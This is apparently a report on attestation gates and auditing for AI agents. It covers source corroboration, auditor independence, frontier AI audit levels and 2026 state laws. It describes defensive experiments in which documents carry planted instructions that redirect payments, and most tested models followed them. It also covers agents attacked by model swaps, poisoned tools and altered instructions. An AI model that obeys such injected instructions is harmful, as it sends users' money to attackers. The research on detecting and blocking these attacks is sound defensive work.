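About 15 per cent of the entities have three or more issuing domains, the minimum for getting the right answer when one is corrupted. Pandey and colleagues call this figure an upper bound, because authorities may rely on the same upstream information or coordinate their listings. To find the true count, they would have to match each listing's sanctions programme, its legal basis and the restrictions it imposes.

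These listings also may not confirm the same fact. If the United States and the European Union both sanction a company, they have made two decisions under two bodies of law. A bank that must obey US sanctions needs to know about the US decision, which the European listing can't confirm. The 15 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often a gate would find corroboration for the fact it needs. It also covers only sanctions, not prescriptions or payments.

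Pandey and colleagues simulated an attacker who changed an npm package's registry entry to point to a malicious repository. A gate that relied on the registry alone accepted the false repository every time. A gate that also required matching evidence from the repository accepted none across the 450 packages. With only two sources, the second gate could detect the conflict and abstain, but it couldn't determine which source was right.

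They also considered using a repository's reputation as a third source, since an attacker can't easily fake years of history. Of 307 repositories, 74 per cent were at least two years old and had at least three contributors and 50 stars from users. But an old and popular repository may have nothing to do with a package said to come from it, so they treat reputation only as a reason to consider a repository.

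### Payments with one corrupted document

Pandey and colleagues then tested their system on simulated payments with five AI models. Each model handled 80 cases, and in each case it had to extract the payee, the account and the amount from five documents. In 54 of the cases, one document contained a planted instruction meant to change one of these values. The system fixed the transaction and the list of acceptable sources from the user's request before the model read anything, so a corrupted document could not redirect the payment to a different invoice.

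The model read each document separately, and the system combined the five answers with the rule that tolerates one dissenter. For comparison, the same model read all five documents together and proposed a payment directly. Claude Opus 4.8 never followed the planted instruction when it read the corrupted document on its own, and the other four models always did.

| Model | Wrong payments proposed after reading all documents together | Wrong payments with the voting rule |
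|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Under the rule, the system made no wrong payments, even with the four models that always followed the planted instruction. That instruction could affect only one of five votes, because the model never read the corrupted document alongside the honest ones. When no document was corrupt, the system abstained in one of 26 cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and in none with the other models. In a separate run with three documents and a rule that required full agreement, the attacks led to abstentions instead of correct payments, and the system also abstained in up to 12 per cent of cases with no attack.

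These results are encouraging but limited. With 54 attacks per model, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 or 6 per cent. Each attack corrupted only one document, which is exactly the amount of corruption the rule can withstand under the theorem, so the test mainly checks whether the software implements the rule correctly. The planted instructions also didn't adapt to the defence. Pandey and colleagues did run an adaptive attacker through 2,000 simulated cases without a model, and it never forced a wrong payment, but they haven't tested one against live models.

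They also compared the system with simplified versions of two other defences, using another 80 payments per model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, their system made 98 per cent of the payments correctly. A defence that refuses to act on values found only in untrusted documents made none. One that used a list of approved suppliers and a spending cap made 29 per cent correctly, partly because it had to refuse every new supplier, and it also sent some wrong payments.

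The comparison favours a voting system because every payment came with five separate sources. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hempel and colleagues used to test their AI judge, gives only one source for each fact. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a defence based on corroboration would abstain throughout that benchmark. Few sanctioned entities have even three sources, so many real tasks may resemble AgentDojo more than this test.

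### The reader that all sources share

In the payment test, one model read every document. A fault in that model, its prompt, or the code that standardizes names and amounts could turn five honest documents into five matching errors. A dishonest company hosting the model could cause the same errors deliberately. If the dependency sets included the reader, it would appear in every set, and the corruption-distinct count for every fact would fall to one. Pandey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the reader extracts facts from honest documents correctly, which they acknowledge as a limit of their guarantee.

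They also measured how often the reader failed, running 150 more cases with each of the five models and again with a mixed panel in which a different model read each document. Each set-up gave 654 readings of honest documents. A single misreading does little harm, because the rule tolerates one dissenter when there is no attack and abstains when there is one. Misreadings are dangerous when several honest documents yield the same wrong value and outvote the rest. No two honest documents in the same case yielded the same wrong value in any set-up, which puts the rate of such coincidences below about 2 per cent per set-up. The test could not cover a malicious provider, and it used generated documents that may be easier to read than real invoices.

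The errors came from a supplier's name that contained Cyrillic letters. Some models occasionally converted these to Latin ones, so the software treated two correct readings as different names. Claude Opus 4.8 did this most often, in 7.5 per cent of readings, but did so consistently and never caused an abstention. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched between the two spellings and abstained in 4 per cent of cases. Such abstentions delay valid payments, but none of the errors sent money to the wrong company.

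When a gate receives signed attestations with fixed fields, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's design, it can read them with ordinary software instead of a model, for example by checking that a field called "tests passed" contains "true". This removes the model as a shared point of failure for the gate. An attester may still use a model to produce its answer, and two attesters that use the same model share it as a control domain. Every dependency set still includes the gate's own software, and an attacker who controls that software doesn't need to corrupt any attester.

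## What keeps an attester honest when the party it checks pays it?

An attester that guards its own key and runs its own servers can still depend on the party it checks for its income. Suppose a clinic's agent needs a drug-interaction check for every prescription, and the clinic chooses the service that provides it. Service A confirms 95 per cent of requests, while Service B, which is more careful, confirms 85 per cent. The clinic uses B, but its staff mostly notice that B holds up their work, so at the end of the year the clinic switches to A. Nobody asked for a false answer, but B lost a client because it refused more requests. If enough clinics choose this way, careful services have to lower their standards or close.

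Separate keys and servers don't protect an attester from pressure by the party that pays it, because the pressure comes through the contract. Pandey and colleagues' corruption-distinct count can reflect this pressure. If a vendor pays three attesters and can replace any of them, a cautious organisation would add the vendor to all three dependency sets, and the count would fall to one. That may be too strict for an attester with a thousand clients, which can afford to lose one client.

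The payer's incentives also depend on who is harmed by a false confirmation. A company that buys a security scan of its own software suffers if the scan is wrong, so it has some reason to want a strict scanner. The danger is greatest when the payer gains from a confirmation and someone else bears the loss if it is false, as when a factory pays for its own pollution audit and its neighbours breathe the smoke.

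### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this incentive comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

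Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But control plants that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

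The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The 240 control plants kept the existing system. Duflo and colleagues changed four things for the other 233, which were chosen at random.

1. *Assignment.* A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. *Pay.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small margin.
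3. *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically 10 days after the audit. The colleges never audited this class of plant, so they didn't compete with the firms they were checking.
4. *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

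Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors, which made the two groups comparable.

| Result near the end of year two | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
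| Smoke-particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings that back-checkers found there | 19% | 14% |

Under the existing system, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but back-checkers found that only about 56 per cent were. For smoke particles, auditors reported nearly three quarters of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while back-checkers found 59 per cent of plants above it. A narrow pass presumably attracts less attention than a wide one. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but didn't end them, as the remaining cluster below the limit shows.

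Some audit firms worked at both reformed and control plants at the same time, 9 of them in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at a control plant, so their honesty depended on the terms of the job. Vetting attesters for good character before registering their keys therefore doesn't solve this problem.

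Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit, so a fifth of one is a large amount. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The average depends on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

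Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

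More checking had less effect when the consequences stayed remote. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a parallel trial in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), written for the study's funder. The trial raised the regulator's own inspections from two to four a year per plant. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly in the preliminary analysis.

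### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of any one reform, because every reformed plant received all of them. Even the figures in the table include the effect of accuracy pay, since the comparison took place after it started.

The study offers hints about two parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise its timing, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at control plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

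Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher pay and still accept a side payment. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. And random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. This reasoning is convincing, but it rests on economic theory and earlier research, and the experiment didn't test it.

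The conflict of interest probably carries over to attesters for AI agents, since it depends on who hires the attester and not on what the attester measures. Random assignment may even be easier to apply than it was in Gujarat. Auditors there were assigned once a year, but a gate could draw an attester at random for each request, so a vendor would have no single attester to win over. A gate also refuses automatically when an attestation is missing, so an attester's honest refusal blocks the action immediately. But this also gives the vendor a stronger reason to seek a lenient attester.

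Back-checks are harder to transfer because some preconditions depend on judgment. A second party can look up a doctor's licence as easily as the first, but two honest physicians may disagree about whether a drug suits a patient. In such cases, paying attesters for accuracy would reward them for guessing what the back-checker will say.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could impose the scheme, and few markets for agent software have one. Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether plants would have tolerated a levy. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, based mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

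### The allegations against Delve

Companies that handle other people's data often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor evaluates their internal controls over security, availability and privacy. An organisation might ask for one before it lets a vendor's AI agent into its systems. Delve sells software that automates preparation for these audits. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the company reached a valuation of $300 million before anonymous reports on Substack accused it of wrongdoing.

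The accuser alleges that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

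Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, has dropped it. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which takes the accuser's side, also mentions a class action. Neither the lawsuit nor Y Combinator's decision is a finding of fact, so the allegations remain unproven on this evidence.

WeMoral also says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo. If that is accurate, its significance depends on which passages match. Companies that use the same software could reasonably share a template for describing their password rules, but an auditor's account of what it tested and found at one company should not match the account for another.

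In an audit, the company prepares the evidence, perhaps with software like Delve's, and the auditor tests it and writes the conclusion. These two jobs need to stay separate. A legal commentary published by Mondaq says the accuser alleges that Delve generated fraudulent audit reports as well as fabricated evidence. If so, the party preparing the evidence also wrote the conclusions, and the auditor's signature added no independent check. Delve disputes this, saying the auditors reached their own opinions.

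Relying on a platform for referrals could weaken an auditor's independence even if nobody fabricated anything. A company seeking its first SOC 2 report is one client, but a platform that recommends auditors can supply hundreds. An auditor that refuses too many of the platform's customers risks losing all of them, whoever pays the fees. Anyone judging an attester's independence therefore needs to know who sends it work as well as who pays it.

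Mondaq's commentary suggests asking who performed an audit, whether they had a conflict of interest, and whether the findings are plausible. Reports of "zero incidents" at dozens or hundreds of organisations, for example, should prompt some questions. Customers have their own reason to ask, because IANS Research warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may be liable.

### Comparing the safeguards

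| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the attester | Shopping for leniency | The client loses its choice, and someone has to run the assignment | Part of the Gujarat package, never tested alone |
| Fees go through a common pool | Payment that depends on the answer | Someone has to set the fee and collect the money | Part of the Gujarat package, with research money in the pool |
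| Limits on other business with the client | Use of a larger contract as leverage | The attester gives up income, and the client needs another supplier | Indirect, from credit ratings |
| Rotation | A relationship too comfortable for refusals | Each new attester has to learn the client's systems | Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reports |
| Cooling-off periods | Leniency towards a future employer | Staff have fewer jobs open to them | The Gujarat experiment didn't test this |
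| Liability | Profit from a false confirmation | Insurance, higher fees and more wrongful refusals | Gujarat's threat of decertification was too weak on its own |
| ISO/IEC 17020 classes | Undisclosed ties between an inspector and what it inspects | Accreditation and organisational changes | The classes describe structure and don't measure honesty |

The safeguards with the best evidence, assignment and pooled fees, need someone with authority over the whole market. A single company can adopt most of the others, but there is less reason to think those safeguards work on their own.

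Requiring companies to rotate auditors would do more to keep the auditors honest if a third party picked the successor. A Gujarat plant had to change its audit firm after three years, but it chose the replacement, so it could move from one lenient firm to another. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the law didn't include it.

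That act did restrict the non-audit services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Research on credit ratings supports the concern behind this restriction. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A ban on side business removes some of that pressure, but the company still pays the auditor for the audit.

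Sarbanes-Oxley also has a one-year cooling-off rule, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. A vendor could likewise try to influence an automated attester by offering jobs to the engineers who set its thresholds. A cooling-off rule for those engineers would be easy to adopt, but it wouldn't make the attester less dependent on fees.

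Liability keeps an attester honest only if someone discovers its false statements and it can pay for the damage. Gujarat's auditors could in theory lose their licence, but the regulator barely reviewed their reports. Heavy liability can also make an attester too cautious. If it must pay for every false confirmation but for no wrongful refusal, it will refuse whenever it has a doubt, and patients would go without drugs they need.

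ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, classifies them by their ties to what they inspect. In its 2012 edition, a Type A body is a third party that has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning or using the items it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A Type C body may belong to a company that makes or supplies the items and may also inspect for outsiders, but the same person normally can't both make and inspect an item.

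These classes help a gate's operator see what kind of separation an attester has, but they don't determine who pays it. A Type A body can charge the client whose equipment it inspects, and Gujarat's outside audit firms could probably have met the main structural test for that class. The standard forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results, but a firm can obey that rule and still worry about losing the client.

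Charging in advance is a cheap partial remedy. In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge companies up front for ratings, so a company could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the result. An attester could do likewise, charging the same price for a refusal as for a confirmation. The client could still leave the next year, but it could not use the fee to influence the current result.

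### The case for letting the client choose

Taking the choice of attester away from clients can lead to worse matches. A hospital usually knows which attesters understand its records system, and a random draw might give the job to a firm that has only worked with online shops. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for complex work such as financial audits, where learning a client's books takes time, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

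When companies choose their own attesters, an attester can also earn more by working faster, whereas one with a flat fee and a fixed assignment earns nothing extra by finishing sooner. WeMoral puts the normal time for a SOC 2 audit at six to twelve months, which is a long wait for a small company with a customer ready to sign. Some of the demand for fast compliance software comes from this delay, and much of the evidence collection can be automated honestly.

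Reputation may also keep attesters honest if buyers care about accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, even in Gujarat. They also expect concentrated markets to encourage better audits, because a large firm has more to lose. But they point to recent American history as evidence that this isn't enough without oversight.

As a compromise, the client could specify the expertise it needs and an outside body could choose the attester. A hospital, for example, could ask for an attester that knows its records system, and the outside body could pick one at random from those that qualify. Penalizing attesters that miss a published response time would encourage speed without rewarding confirmations. Where a false confirmation would harm only the client, it is usually fine to let the client choose its own attester.

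### When a vendor sells both the agent and the check

Suppose a vendor sells clinics an agent that renews prescriptions, together with a service that attests to each patient's eligibility. A patient is eligible with a previous prescription, a recent blood test and no dangerous drug interaction. The service has its own signing key, which the agent can't access. The clinic pays the vendor $5 for each renewal issued and nothing for a refusal.

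In this invented case, the agent handles 100,000 requests a year, and 10,000 of them fail at least one condition. A perfectly accurate service would confirm 90,000 and earn the vendor $450,000. If it also confirmed half the ineligible requests, the vendor would earn another $25,000 and get fewer complaints from the clinic. The clinic would probably not object, because it also earns money from renewals. The 5,000 patients who received drugs they weren't eligible for would bear the risk.

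The vendor may know its agent's weaknesses better than any outsider, and a serious accident might ruin its business. But an accident is uncertain and might never be traced to the attestation, whereas the extra revenue arrives every month. Putting the eligibility service in a separate team, much like a Type C inspection body, would keep one engineer from building both products, but the same managers would still set both budgets.

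The first change is to have the clinic pay for each check whatever the answer. This removes the extra $25,000, although the vendor still wants to keep the clinic happy. The second is to get as many answers as possible from sources other than the vendor. The laboratory can sign the blood test and a pharmacy network can supply the earlier prescription, so the vendor's service only collects them.

That leaves the interaction check, which involves some judgement. The clinic could buy it from a company that doesn't sell agents, but if the clinic alone chooses the company, it can still choose a lenient one. A health insurer that pays for treating drug reactions has a better reason to want accuracy. The insurer could keep a list of qualified services, have the gate draw one at random for each request, and pay them all the same fee from a common fund. A separate reviewer, who gets no work from the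 vendor or the clinic, would recheck a sample of the answers.

A small clinic may find all this too expensive and prefer the vendor's package, which works on the first day. That could be reasonable for renewing a mild acne cream, provided someone else repeats a sample of the vendor's checks, but the vendor's signature shouldn't be enough to renew a blood thinner.

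## Who can attest that an AI system is approved for deployment?

In addition to attestations about each patient, a clinic that buys a renewal agent may want an attestation that someone has assessed this version of the system and approved it for this use. An *assessor* tests the system and reports the findings. An *approver*, such as a manager or a public official, decides whether the system may go into service.

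The gate should require the approver's signature because the approver's decision, like a licensing board's, settles whether the system is approved, even if the decision is poor. The approver should read the assessor's report, but that report, like a laboratory's, can be wrong, and a finding of no evidence of danger isn't permission to deploy. A gate that treats the report as permission would allow deployment without anyone having approved it.

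One system may need several approvals. The developer decides whether to release the model, the clinic decides whether to use it for prescription renewals, and a regulator may also have to agree, as Utah did for its prescribing pilots. The developer's approval isn't enough for the clinic, because a developer can responsibly release a general-purpose model that nobody has tested on prescriptions.

### Five possible assessors

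| Assessor | Access | Expertise | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety team | Potentially everything | Knows the system best, but may share the company's blind spots | Complete, since the developer employs it |
| Private auditor | Whatever a contract or law provides | Varies by firm, and few have done this work | High if the developer chooses and pays it |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Internal work as it happens, if the company allows it | Can specialise in AI safety | An outside employer, but access often depends on the company's goodwill |
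| Government institute | Often agreed with the developer | Can build a specialist team | No fees from the developer, but it may need the developer's cooperation |
| Regulator | Can demand evidence if the law says so | Often has to hire or borrow specialists | Usually the lowest |

A developer's safety team has access that outsiders can't easily match, but its managers also want to release the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such teams face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a deadline. A private auditor paid by the developer may face similar pressure, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

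An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside organization. In September 2026 the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could watch decisions being made instead of reconstructing them from documents months later. But evaluators who work beside the developers every day may come to share their assumptions, and a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge.

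Government institutes already test some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. So an assessor can improve a system without the power to block its release, at least when the developer is willing to listen.

### What an audit of a frontier developer would involve

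*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes in detail how outside auditors could assess the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use nonpublic information to check the companies' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

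| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
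| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, decision and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 infeasible. They also call the cost estimates very uncertain.

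An audit's level affects what an approver can conclude from it. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At that level, the auditor largely takes the company's word for how it works internally. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and check that the model under audit is the one customers are using. An attestation based on an audit should state the level, because "audited" could refer to either level.

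Auditors need broad access because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four forms of it.

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier preview version runs elsewhere.
- The company later gives the same model a new tool or loosens a filter, so the finding no longer fits what customers use.
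- Each component is safe by itself, but an agent that chains them together can do harm.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can steal the model from a poorly protected internal server and run it without the safeguards.

The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Such an audit is suited to judging the developer, but a clinic can't learn from it whether an agent built on the model renews prescriptions safely. Brundage and colleagues agree that particular high-risk settings also need their own assessments.

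The paper's independence rules become stricter at higher levels. All auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. At AAL-2, they would also need cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and auditing, and income from a range of sources. Only AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. This leaves the conflict of interest in place at the two levels closest to practical use. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but the results from Gujarat suggest introducing them early.

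Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but people with less to gain still need to test the proposal.

### Objections from expertise, secrecy and cost

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that Illinois now requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. A competent audit needs people who understand machine learning, computer security and company governance, and many of them already work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues reply that a lead auditor can hire specialists for work it can't do itself, and that an accreditation scheme could set standards. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees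 company auditors in the United States. These plans are sensible but will take years, and Brundage and colleagues list expanding auditing without lowering its quality among the most urgent unsolved problems.

Secrecy is an easier problem to address. Developers have good reason to protect their models, since a leak could help competitors or criminals. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already see confidential material under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues propose similar methods. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and the board could get the full report while the public gets a redacted one. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. The paper also describes software that lets an outsider test a model without copying it or revealing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI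 Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Audits cost the largest companies little relative to their revenue. For a company that earns $500 million a year, a $600,000 audit is 0.12 per cent of revenue and a $1 million audit is 0.2 per cent. The share would be larger for smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something and that careful companies could lose ground if their less careful competitors don't pay for audits too, which they see as a reason for wide participation. Automation might lower the price, but they expect that higher stakes could justify spending the savings on more thorough audits.

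Delay may be the more serious drawback. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the developer can change the system many times before it ends. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year. They also propose a new review after each major release and automatic monitoring for everything that changes faster.

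### What Illinois and California require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

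The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor signs a report that states whether the company has substantially complied and describes any material deviations, the company's internal controls, and the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

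The audit checks whether a company complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. Each company writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company followed its framework even if that framework was weak. The law defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. That definition excludes errors such as an agent mistakenly renewing one patient's blood thinner.

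California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because one done under a standard from this scheme would count as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

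The second law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls that state law requires must register first. Auditors must list in each report what they couldn't assess, and keep the evidence for ten years. Registration doesn't mean that the state endorses the auditor.

| Rule | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
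|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The state must consider how auditors manage conflicts | No interest likely to impair independence |
| Payment by the developer | Allowed if it doesn't depend on the result | Allowed at market rates if it doesn't depend on the result | Reasonable pay allowed |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule in the audit section | No specific rule | Banned |
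| Moving from developer to auditor | No specific rule in the audit section | No specific rule | 12-month wait for staff who had a material role in what the audit covers |
| Moving from auditor to developer | No specific rule in the audit section | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit |

AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow those of their profession. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them start negotiating for a job once their part in the audit is over, so an auditor can still hope to be hired by the company while writing the report.

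All three laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. SB 315 and the criteria in SB 813 rule out a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor that reports serious problems can still lose next year's contract.

### Who can stop a deployment?

None of these laws lets the auditor block deployment. The Illinois law's audit section requires the company to publish even an unfavourable report, but it doesn't require a favourable one before the company releases a model. SB 813 states that nobody has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of deploying an AI system.

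The Illinois General Assembly made a disclosure statement a condition of deployment. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid a fee. A gate could easily check whether the statement is current. But the statement covers matters such as the company's name, offices and owners, so it's closer to a company registration than a safety approval.

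The White House accord of September 2026 gives outsiders no legal veto either. Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company can break its promise by ignoring its auditor without breaking the law. The pledges on embedded evaluators have the same weakness unless a company signs a binding contract that lets the evaluator halt a release.

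Regulators are in a stronger position where a deployment is illegal without their consent. The Doctronic programme depends on a state waiver, so Utah could have suspended it, but refused to.

Customers can also create their own veto. A hospital can set its gate to refuse every action by an agent that lacks current approval from an auditor of the hospital's choice. The auditor can then keep the agent from acting in that hospital, though it can't stop the developer from selling the agent elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, which would put developers under the same pressure from a much larger customer.

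### Making the approval checkable

An approval has to identify one configuration, one use and an end date. A gate can't use a certificate stating that "the renewal agent is safe", because the certificate doesn't specify which agent it covers or what that agent may do. The clinic's approval might look like this invented example.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approver | The clinic's medical director |
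| Model | Renewal model 4.1, with a hash of its files |
| Tools | Hashes of the code for record lookup, interaction checks and prescription requests |
| Instructions | A hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives |
| Use | Renewing drugs on the clinic's list for adult patients |
| Evidence | A hash of the assessor's report |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |

The approver signs all the fields together. When the agent requests a renewal, the gate does the following.

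1. It verifies the signature and confirms that the policy lets this person approve this use.
2. It checks that the approval hasn't expired and that the request falls within the approved use.
3. It obtains a fresh signed report of the model, tools and instructions that are running now.
4. It compares the report with the approval and refuses the renewal if anything differs.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) presents a prototype that already makes the comparison in the last two steps, for agents that send requests between organisations. In the released software, an agent's own organisation signs a record of the agent's approved model, tools and prompt hash. Each request includes a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares this report with the record.

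They tested a simpler version in a simulated group of universities. They attacked an agent by changing its configuration in three ways, and ran each attack up to 75 times across five AI models, with and without the comparison.

| Change to the agent | Attacks stopped without the comparison | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
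| Altered instructions | 27% | 100% |

Without the comparison, an attack failed only if the model refused to comply. The swapped model never refused, because it was doing the agent's normal work. The agent's key and certificate hadn't changed, so identity checks couldn't detect the swap. All the security checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

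The perfect scores show that the comparison works when the gate receives accurate information, but not that the gate will receive it. In the test, the check ran in the same process as the agent and relied on what the host computer reported. An attacker who controls that computer could run one model and report another. The released version has the same weakness because the agent's host produces the report. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware evidence as a remedy but haven't implemented it.

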